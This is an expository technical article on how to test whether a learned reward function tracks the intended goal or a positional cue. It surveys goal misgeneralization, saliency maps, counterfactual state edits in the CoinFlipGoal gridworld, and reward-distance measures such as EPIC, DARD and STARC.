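# Testing whether a learned reward tracks the goal or its usual position

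## Learned rewards, positional cues and three ways to test for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects a large total. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to write down a suitable rule for calculating the reward for driving a car or scrambling an egg, so researchers often fit a function to data about what people want and use its output as the reward. That function is called a learned reward, or reward model.

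A learned reward can fit its data by tracking the wrong feature. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a car whose brake indicator lights up every time the human driver brakes. A reward fitted to that driver's behaviour may depend on the light, although the light doesn't cause the driver to brake. The same can happen with position. If the goal is in one place throughout the data, a reward that responds to the place fits as well as one that responds to the goal, and the difference appears only when the goal moves.

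In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) built a small case of this, a video game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. An algorithm generates a new maze from a random seed for each round of play, or episode (procedural generation), but the cheese is always in the top right corner. A state $s$ is everything about the game at one moment: the walls, the mouse and the cheese. An action $a$ is a step in one of four directions. A transition $(s, a, s')$ consists of a state, the action taken there and the next state. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each transition; we set it to 1 when the mouse lands on the cheese, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, and tries to maximise the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where the discount $\gamma$, a number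 between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

### How researchers learn a reward

The simplest method is regression, which requires a true reward to copy. Michaud and colleagues recorded transitions from an expert player and trained a neural network to predict the game's own reward for each one. The network isn't needed to play the game, but it is useful for research because the labels contain no human error, so one would expect the learned reward to be more faithful than one learned from human data.

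Most practical systems use preference comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward $\hat r$ with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \hat r(A)}{\exp \hat r(A) + \exp \hat r(B)}$$

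Here $\hat r(A)$ is the reward summed over clip A, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers A. Equal sums give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for clip A gives about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this formula as standard for language models, with whole responses in place of clips.

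Only the difference between the sums enters the formula, so the data cannot determine the zero point of the scale. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that in general no unique reward maximises the likelihood of preference data, though one does if the reward of some reference action is already known. This ambiguity is harmless, unlike the ambiguity over whether the reward tracks the cheese or its usual position.

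A third approach starts from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed optimal behaviour and finds a reward that would make it optimal. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the basic form. Given recordings of a skilled mouse's routes, the algorithm looks for a reward under which those routes are the best available. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies because it makes all routes equally good, so the method needs another rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Later versions also allow for demonstrators who make mistakes.

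### Rewards, value functions and goals inferred from behaviour

Many agents also learn a value function, or critic, which is easy to confuse with a learned reward. It estimates the return the agent can expect from a state onwards. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and a mouse walks straight to the cheese, the value one step away is 1. Three steps away it is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, although the reward for the next step is 0, and ten steps away it is about 0.39. A correct value function therefore rises smoothly as the mouse nears the top right corner, as long as the cheese is there. High value near the corner is a sign of a fault only if it remains there after someone moves the cheese. The same slope in a learned reward would need explaining even before the cheese is moved, because the true reward is constant everywhere except at the cheese.

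A goal inferred from behaviour is different again. Here nobody fits a function to human judgements. An observer watches the trained agent and asks which reward its behaviour would suit. Langosco and colleagues call the answer the behavioural objective and write the inference as Bayes' rule,

$$p(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\, p(R),$$

where $\tau$ is the observed run and $p(R)$ is how plausible each candidate reward was beforehand. When an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there, a goal that called for nearly the same behaviour in training, they speak of goal misgeneralization. Their agents received the true reward throughout training, so the fault cannot lie in a reward model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, study the other fault. Reward misidentification, in their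 definition, occurs when a learned reward has low error on held-out data and yet produces poor behaviour, by the true reward, once an agent optimises it.

Evidence about a policy, a value function or a learned reward is weak evidence about the other two. In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level, Langosco and colleagues found that a single agent's policy and value function had learned different proxies. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap between policies and reward models. McKinney and colleagues learned a reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from synthetic preferences while training an agent on it. They then froze the reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The more training the original agent had during reward learning, the better it ran and the worse the new agent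 did. They suspect that clips from a well-trained agent show mostly good running, so the learned reward gives a beginner little guidance.

### Kinds of positional cue

A positional cue is a feature of something's position in space or time that coincides with the goal in training but is not the goal. It can be an absolute place, such as the top right corner of the maze, or a direction, such as "further right is better". A direction has no end point, so an agent that follows it would continue past the place where the goal used to be.

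A signed offset is a subtler cue because it is nearly the right quantity. Tien and colleagues trained rewards for a simulated robot that feeds a patient. In almost all the data, the spoon approaches from in front of the face. Let $x$ be the gap between spoon and mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. When $x$ is positive, it equals the distance $|x|$, so smaller is better by both measures. At $x = -15$, the spoon is behind the patient's head, 15 cm from the mouth, but the offset is lower than at the mouth, where $x = 0$. A reward that improves as $x$ falls therefore ranks this position above feeding the patient. The learned reward in their experiments had this flaw.

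A positional cue can also be a place in a sequence. In recordings of successful attempts at a task, progress increases with the frame number. In a list of candidate answers, the better one may come first more than half the time.

### What the data leave open

The reward $R_{\text{cheese}}$ is 1 when the mouse reaches the cheese, and $R_{\text{corner}}$ is 1 when it reaches the top right corner. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 mazes with one run of 50 transitions in each, every run ends at the cheese, and the cheese is always in the corner. Both functions output 1 on the same 1,000 transitions and 0 on the other 49,000, so both have zero error in regression. Every clip has the same total reward under both, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities are identical, and a demonstrator who is optimal under one is optimal under the other. Unlike overfitting, this ambiguity would not show up on held-out mazes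 from the same generator or shrink with more training mazes, because the cheese would be in the corner in those mazes too.

Now suppose that 2% of the mazes, 20 of them, have the cheese somewhere else, and that the mouse in those runs reaches it without crossing the corner. $R_{\text{corner}}$ is still right about the other 980 mazes and gets one transition wrong in each of the 20, so its accuracy over 50,000 transitions is 99.96%. Accuracy per transition is a poor measure here, though, since a function that always outputs 0 would score 98%. With comparisons, suppose there is one pair per maze, where one clip reaches the cheese and the other reaches neither cheese nor corner. $R_{\text{corner}}$ gets 980 pairs right and does no better than chance on the other 20, for a score of about 99%. Human error narrows the gap further. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10%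 of the time. Under that assumption, the right reward would match 95% of the labels and the wrong one about 94%.

The 20 odd mazes are still worth including because they make the likelihood favour $R_{\text{cheese}}$, though only by a margin that a summary score hides. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved how the policy generalised. Those policies were trained on the true reward, and a reward model might need more or fewer such levels. A level like this, where pursuing the proxy leads to poor performance on the intended goal, is called a distinguishing level.

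Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that even infinite data can leave part of the reward undetermined. If people compare complete runs from the game's ordinary starting states, the reward of any transition that no such run can reach may take any value. When the cheese is always in the corner, every state with the cheese elsewhere is unreachable, and $R_{\text{cheese}}$ and $R_{\text{corner}}$ disagree only on those states. If people can compare arbitrary fragments of play, including fragments that begin in states the game never produces, only the rewards of transitions that break the game's rules remain undetermined. The theorem assumes that human errors follow the Bradley-Terry pattern exactly, which real errors will not, but it still implies that the judges in the maze example should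 see some clips with the cheese moved.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, demonstrations also leave the reward undetermined on events of probability zero. In practice, the learning algorithm's inductive bias toward some functions over others determines the reward on those events.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguities from harmful ones. The harmless kind, representational unidentifiability, includes differences in scale and offset. If a reward depends only on the state, multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the optimal behaviour in any environment, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent. They also include the constant reward, which is compatible with all behaviour. No experiment can remove this kind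 of ambiguity, but it mostly doesn't matter. The harmful kind, experimental unidentifiability, occurs when two rewards would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any observed so far.

Amin and Singh's example is a small grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a second square y on the way may be mildly rewarding too. The agent's behavior under one set of walls cannot show which is true. When the walls are rearranged so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which rules out the explanation that only x is rewarding. In simulations on 10 × 10 grids, with rewards between 0 and 10, Amin and Singh tried many single environments and many settings of a standard algorithm. Even the best combination had an error above 5 on the worst square. An experimenter who can choose any transition rules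 can reach any desired precision, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares.

The mouse's corner is an example of experimental unidentifiability, and Langosco and colleagues link goal misgeneralization in general to the same problem. The remedy is to use more varied environments.

### Different outputs, same behaviour

For rewards on transitions there is a further harmless ambiguity, and it complicates every test that looks at a reward's output. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can add a certain kind of bonus to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with $\Phi = 0$ at states that end the episode. The new reward is

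$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping. In the maze, let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps to the top right corner, wherever the cheese is, and keep $\gamma = 0.9$. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 earns a bonus of $0.9 \times (-4) + 5 = 1.4$, and the step back earns $-0.5$. Anyone who inspected these outputs would conclude that the reward tracks the corner.

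However, every route from a given start receives the same total discounted bonus, because the potentials along the way cancel. A mouse that starts at distance 5 and walks to cheese in the corner collects bonuses of 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which after discounting add up to exactly 5. If the cheese is instead one step from the start in the opposite direction, the single step onto it earns a bonus of $0 - (-5) = 5$. The best route under $R'$ is therefore the best route under $R$, which leads to the cheese. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, can make the agent's best policy a bad one in some environment.

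*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even unlimited demonstration data can at best identify a reward up to such a shaping term. A learned reward may therefore include one, so its raw values can seem to track position even when the optimal behaviour under that reward is sound.

### Varying the goal, editing a state, reading a saliency map

The most direct test varies the goal's position across episodes. For a policy, the experimenter places the cheese at random and records whether the mouse goes to the cheese or to the corner. For a reward model, the experimenter can score transitions from the new mazes and compare the scores with the true reward, which shows whether the outputs are right. Alternatively, the experimenter can train a new policy on the frozen reward in those mazes, as McKinney and colleagues did in unaltered environments. This shows whether optimising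 the reward leads to the right behaviour, and it avoids the shaping problem. However, it takes a lot of compute, and a poor result may only mean that the new policy trained badly. Neither option shows which cue is responsible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, it could be following a place, a direction or the look of the walls at the corner.

A state edit changes one element of a state and holds everything else fixed. Michaud and colleagues call such hand-made states counterfactual inputs, and they use them to test specific guesses about a reward. Two edits, to the mouse's square and to the cheese's, are enough to tell the two candidate rewards apart:

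| The mouse arrives at | Cheese lies in | $R_{\text{cheese}}$ | $R_{\text{corner}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the corner | the corner | 1 | 1 |
| the corner | the centre | 0 | 1 |
| the centre | the centre | 1 | 0 |
| the centre | the corner | 0 | 0 |

Only the top and bottom rows occur in training. The same edits can test a value function, by checking whether the high values move with the cheese, or a policy, by checking whether the chosen action changes. But an edited state may resemble nothing in the training data. McKinney and colleagues learned rewards for a two-room gridworld in which the agents had mostly stayed in one room. The data barely constrained the reward in the other room, and single networks produced spurious high values there. Because a strange output on an edited state can be noise of this kind, one edit is weak evidence compared with a consistent pattern over many mazes.

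A saliency map is a picture of how sensitive a model's output is to each part of its input. The gradient version comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who worked on image classifiers. If a score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A neural network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image $I_0$ it behaves approximately like one:

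$$S(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The map shows the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel. For a reward model, Michaud and colleagues take the gradient of $R$ with respect to both states of the transition. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, and the changes that most affect the output may not be possible in the game.

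Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, avoid this by blurring the image one patch at a time. With $A$ a blurred copy of the image $I$, and $M$ a mask that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades around it, the altered image is

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency of that spot for a value function is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,(V(I) - V(I'))^2$. For a policy the formula is the same with the network's raw action scores in place of $V$, so one agent has two maps. Michaud and colleagues apply the blur to rewards and record how far the predicted reward moves. Blurring removes information about exactly where things are, and it suits images in which an object covers many neighbouring pixels.

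Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on a cue they had planted. They trained agents to predict an expert's moves from game frames in which a few pixels at the top revealed the expert's most likely move, and trained control agents with random pixels there. The two groups played equally well and looked alike, but the maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games. Of 31 students who watched the agents play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy before they saw the maps, and 58.1% did afterwards.

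The planted cue had its own pixels, but in a training image the cheese and the top right corner share the same pixels. $R_{\text{cheese}}$ and $R_{\text{corner}}$ are both sensitive to that area, so a bright patch there on a saliency map is consistent with either reward. For the map to distinguish them, someone must first edit the state to move the cheese elsewhere. Even then, the map shows only how strongly the output responds to each pixel, and it does not separate a shaping term, which changes no behaviour, from any other change in output. Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses about a reward and counterfactual inputs to test them.

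## A gridworld with the goal in one of two corners

A gridworld is a simulated grid in which an agent moves one square at a time. Michaud and colleagues used gridworlds to study an explicit reward model. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. Most earlier work was on policies. The closest precedent they found, by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos, fitted decision trees to a reward function and interpreted the trees. That method can miss flaws in the original function that the trees don't reproduce.

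They preferred rewards because an objective can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger on the way to the airport in an unfamiliar city can predict where the car will end up, but not which turns the driver will take.

In Michaud and colleagues' environment CoinFlipGoal, each observation is a greyscale image of 11 × 11 pixels. At the start of each episode, the goal block appears at random in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. They fitted the learned reward, a neural network $R(s, s')$, by regression to an expert's episodes. The network takes the images before and after a step as input, but not the action.

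The coin flip already makes the simplest positional cue unreliable, because a reward for being in the top left corner would be wrong in about half of the episodes.

### From a saliency map to a rule

The environment's code needs both images because an agent on the goal hides it. The code finds the goal's position in $s$, then checks whether the agent is there in $s'$. A network that had learned this rule would be sensitive to pixels in both images.

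Michaud and colleagues used gradient saliency maps because single pixels matter in this environment. More elaborate methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, had performed poorly. The gradients were far larger for $s'$ than for $s$. This surprised them because it meant the network was probably not following the true rule.

The map was not enough to identify the actual rule, because many rules use only $s'$. The paper conjectures that the network outputs 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere in $s'$ and 1 otherwise. Each CoinFlipGoal episode has exactly one goal, which disappears only when the agent stands on it, so this rule gives the right answer on every training transition.

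To test the conjecture, they made three transitions by hand. The first had no goal, so the correct reward was 0, but the network's output was close to 1. The second had goals in both corners, with the agent just arriving at one of them. The correct reward was 1, but the output was close to 0. The third had many goals, including one under the agent. The correct reward was 1, but the output was a large negative number.

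The first two results fit the conjecture exactly, but the negative number does not, because the rule as stated only gives 0 or 1. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the network penalises visible goals rather than rewarding their absence. A function that starts at 1 and subtracts about 1 for each visible goal would produce all three outputs. It would probably be easy to learn, since a weighted sum of the pixels in one image can compute it, whereas the true rule requires matching a position across two images.

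### What the coin flip leaves open

In CoinFlipGoal, a learned reward could rely on the agent's position as well as on the absence of a goal block. Let $R_{\text{goal}}$ be the true rule, $R_{\text{absent}}$ the rule that outputs 1 when no goal is visible in $s'$, and $R_{\text{corners}}$ a rule that outputs 1 when the agent is in the top left or bottom right corner. The following table illustrates what each rule would output on six transitions, and is not a result from the paper.

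| The agent arrives at | Goals present | In the expert data? | $R_{\text{goal}}$ | $R_{\text{absent}}$ | $R_{\text{corners}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a corner | one, in that corner | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| an open square | one, in a corner | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a corner | one, in the other corner | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| an open square | none | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a corner | one in each corner | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
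| the centre | one, in the centre | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third row matters most for detecting a reward that tracks position. An expert heads straight for the goal and has no reason to visit the empty corner. If it never goes there, $R_{\text{corners}}$ fits the data perfectly, however many times the coin is flipped. Moving the agent to the empty corner shows that this reward is wrong, and so does moving the goal to the centre.

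The fifth row shows the two-goal transition that Michaud and colleagues tested. Their network's output was near 0, which matches $R_{\text{absent}}$ and rules out the other two rewards, so the network had not learned $R_{\text{corners}}$. An output of 1 would have been much less informative, because a reward that tracked the corners would also have produced it. The test with no goal separates $R_{\text{absent}}$ from $R_{\text{corners}}$ only if the agent is away from both corners.

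Telling all three rules apart takes at least two rows, because each rule outputs either 0 or 1 on any one row. The third and fifth rows are enough, since together they give (0, 1) for $R_{\text{goal}}$, (0, 0) for $R_{\text{absent}}$ and (1, 1) for $R_{\text{corners}}$.

Better training data would help rule out $R_{\text{corners}}$ but not $R_{\text{absent}}$. An agent that wandered at random would sometimes enter the empty corner and receive 0 there, which contradicts $R_{\text{corners}}$. Placing the goal on any of the 121 squares would also work, because experts would constantly cross squares where the goal could have been but wasn't. Neither change would count against $R_{\text{absent}}$, which is correct wherever the single goal is. Only episodes with a different number of goals, or images in which the goal stays visible under the agent, would do that. Varying the goal's position therefore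 tests for positional cues, but a reward can pass this test without depending on whether the agent has reached anything.

### Wrong outputs and a good policy

Michaud and colleagues next moved the learned reward, without retraining it, to an environment called TwoGoals, which has a goal in both corners. The true reward is still 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative everywhere else, so it was wrong almost throughout. (A strict count of visible goals would have given −1 away from the goals, so the network was not an exact counter either.)

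They then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train some policies on the learned reward and others on the true reward. The two kinds of policy earned almost identical returns under the true reward in both TwoGoals and CoinFlipGoal.

The outputs had shifted, but reaching a goal was still the best thing an agent could do. A learned reward of exactly 0 at a goal and −0.1 elsewhere would equal $0.1 \times (R_{\text{goal}} - 1)$, which is the true reward scaled down and shifted. If episodes have a fixed length, the shift adds the same amount to every policy's return. If reaching a goal ends the episode, the small penalty on all other steps gives the agent a further reason to get there quickly.

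The same reward would fail badly after a different change. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. If episodes end at the goal, $R_{\text{absent}}$ gives 1 for reaching the goal, but it gives 1 on every step after the goals have gone. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, those steps add up to as much as $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$. An agent that optimised $R_{\text{absent}}$ would therefore go to the goal-destroying object and earn a true return of 0.

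This failure is a thought experiment, and no agent was trained on it. But the hand-made transition with no goals had already shown the relevant error. That error matters only if the agent can create such a state, which it cannot do in CoinFlipGoal or TwoGoals.

The size of a change in output is a poor guide to its importance. Michaud and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a large positive constant has no effect on behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change the policy substantially, even if the two numbers are close. Saliency maps and state edits show both as changes in output. Michaud and colleagues therefore call their methods conservative, because they highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They also warn that the methods can miss problems and give users a false sense of security.

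### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Michaud and colleagues suggest that better tools could start from EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, a measure that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed to ignore differences that cannot affect the optimal policy. It has two steps. The first removes potential shaping, the harmless bonus that depends only on where a step starts and ends:

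$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently at random, and $A$ is a random action. Suppose $R$ contains a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. The average of $-R(s,A,S')$ then contains $+\Phi(s)$, which cancels the $-\Phi(s)$. The average of $\gamma R(s',A,S')$ contains $-\gamma\Phi(s')$, which cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$. This leaves an average of $\Phi$ over all states, which the last term removes.

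The second step measures the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Shifts and positive rescaling don't affect correlation, so the shrunken copy $0.1 \times (R_{\text{goal}} - 1)$ correctly has a distance of 0 from $R_{\text{goal}}$.

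EPIC can also distinguish rewards that can't be told apart by comparing the policies trained on them. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid, Path and Cliff, which have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour to avoid a heavy penalty, while the best policy under Path doesn't. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

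They prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for $R_A$ and $R_B$, then, measured by $R_A$, $\pi_B$ falls short of $\pi_A$ by at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B).$$

The factor $K$ is large when the coverage distribution rarely includes the transitions that the two policies use. With uniform coverage, it can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions. A grid with 121 squares and two goal positions has 242 states, so with four actions this maximum is about 234,000. The bound is far too loose to estimate the loss, but it guarantees that the loss goes to 0 as the distance does if the coverage is adequate.

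Coverage also matters in practice. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards in PointMaze, where a simulated point has to get around a wall to a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. They also trained policies on each reward and recorded their true return, where values closer to zero are better. They designed one reward, Mirage, to mislead. It matches the true reward except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal.

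| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.2 |
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

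For the learned rewards, the distance predicts the return under all three kinds of coverage, and it also predicts returns in a second maze with the wall moved. But Mirage looks nearly perfect on expert transitions and produces the worst policy in the table. The expert never goes near the false goal, just as the expert in CoinFlipGoal has no reason to enter the empty corner, so comparing rewards only on expert data could miss $R_{\text{corners}}$ in the same way.

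A larger obstacle is that EPIC compares two rewards, so checking whether a learned reward is right requires a correct one to compare it with. Most applications lack a correct reward, although benchmarks provide one. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore describes such distances as particularly suitable when a dataset already includes true rewards.

Gleave and colleagues offer two partial ways around this. A benchmark's creators can carefully train a proxy reward on a large amount of human data and compare other rewards with it. Alternatively, researchers can compare many learned rewards with one another and look for clusters, since Gleave and colleagues reason that a result reached by several methods is more likely to be correct. Clustering is poor at detecting the faults in this section, however. Networks trained by different methods on CoinFlipGoal could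 all learn $R_{\text{absent}}$, which fits all of the data, and so form a large cluster around the wrong rule.

### Successors to EPIC

EPIC first pairs states at random, which produces many impossible transitions. In CoinFlipGoal, it could pair a state whose goal is in the bottom right with the final state of an episode whose goal was in the top left. The second image shows no goal, and the agent is in the top left, not the bottom right, so $R_{\text{absent}}$ gives 1 and $R_{\text{goal}}$ gives 0. EPIC would count this as a difference between the rewards, although no agent can make the transition.

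Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object to such pairs because a learned reward's outputs on them are unreliable. Their example is a home robot that teleports across a room. They propose DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, which changes the averages in the first step:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

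Now $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ one that can follow $s'$, according to a model of the environment. Only the last term still uses pairs that may be impossible, and those are close to possible ones. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD predicted the performance of policies trained on learned rewards significantly better than EPIC did. However, DARD needs the model, and its results are less informative about environments that work differently. It would find little or no difference between $R_{\text{absent}}$ and $R_{\text{goal}}$ in CoinFlipGoal. That is reasonable if the reward will only ever be used there, but misleading if someone might add a goal-destroying object.

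Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Besides shaping, these distances ignore any movement of reward between the possible outcomes of an action that leaves its average unchanged. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 1 and 0 are then equivalent to 0.5 and 0.5. One version replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

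where $V^{\pi}$ is the value function of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The result is how much better action $a$ is than that policy's average choice. The method then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the environment in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible returns. They also prove that any other distance that gives both bounds is equivalent to it up to constant factors, and they show that EPIC gives neither bound. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance with the same norms.

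Estimates are less exact in larger environments. In Reacher, a simulated arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. A reward with a second, false target scored 1.26 and a random reward 1.38, so the estimates ranked the three rewards correctly despite the wrong magnitudes. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that computing value functions can take about as much computation as the policy training that such distances are meant to avoid. Their own distance, SRRD, modifies EPIC for data that cover few transitions. Its motivating case is a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 pairs of squares. An agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them.

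Recent evidence suggests that EPIC is not a reliable predictor of performance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers methods in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. It reports that on ten robot-arm tasks, the resulting rewards had EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Within each task, however, the distance hardly predicted which reward would produce the better policy. The pooled rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on four other control tasks.

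This doesn't directly contradict the PointMaze result. The PointMaze rewards ranged from nearly perfect to useless, while most of these rewards were moderately good. The distances also came from a competent policy's transitions, the same kind of narrow coverage that hid Mirage's flaw. EPIC also deliberately ignores shaping, which can make the optimal policy much easier or harder for a training algorithm to find.

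Another option is to compare how two rewards rank whole runs. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this with a measure called TAC, because training a policy in its environments takes too many resources. TAC requires a large, diverse set of runs and a true reward. On expert runs from CoinFlipGoal, all three rules in the table above would produce the same ranking.

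### Inspecting a reward without a reference

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) follows up Michaud and colleagues more directly. It keeps the idea of ignoring harmless differences but drops the second reward. The method searches for the potential $\Phi$ that makes a reward as simple as possible, for example with most outputs close to 0, and then displays the simplified reward. On a 10 × 10 grid with a goal in the top right corner, it turned heavily shaped rewards back into nearly a single bright square at the goal.

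Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations remained noisy after this treatment. Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that the networks had learned real errors, not just a complicated but valid shaping of the true reward. The method would not fix or hide what is wrong with $R_{\text{absent}}$, but someone would still have to display states with no goal, or with two, to notice it.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, question the use of hand-made states, because an edit can create a situation that no sequence of actions would produce. They instead show the user two short runs that start in the same state and then diverge, with the average reward for each. They tested this on a reward learned from 1,000 expert runs in a gridworld of a burning building, using a neural network in place of a human user.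 The explanations helped the network predict rewards on new runs, though far from perfectly.

Restricting tests to possible runs limits what they can detect, as CoinFlipGoal shows. An agent can walk into the empty corner, so a pair of runs could reveal $R_{\text{corners}}$. Walking cannot remove the goal or add a second one, so $R_{\text{absent}}$ would go undetected until the environment changed.

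Some newer methods learn a reward as program code, so there is no network to interpret. *GRACE* (2025) does this from demonstrations. Its reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, gives a bonus when one number in the state is positive because, according to the comment beside that line, the number is typically positive in expert states. Anyone reading the code can see that the reward may be tracking a by-product of good hopping, whereas finding the equivalent in CoinFlipGoal took a saliency map and three hand-made transitions.

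Results from language models also support testing what a map suggests. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared how much each internal component of two reward models appeared to contribute to the score with how much the score changed when that component's activations were replaced by those from another response. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, so the apparent contributions were no guide to the actual effects in either model. The study examined internal components rather than input pixels, so its result does not carry over directly to gradients on a gridworld image.

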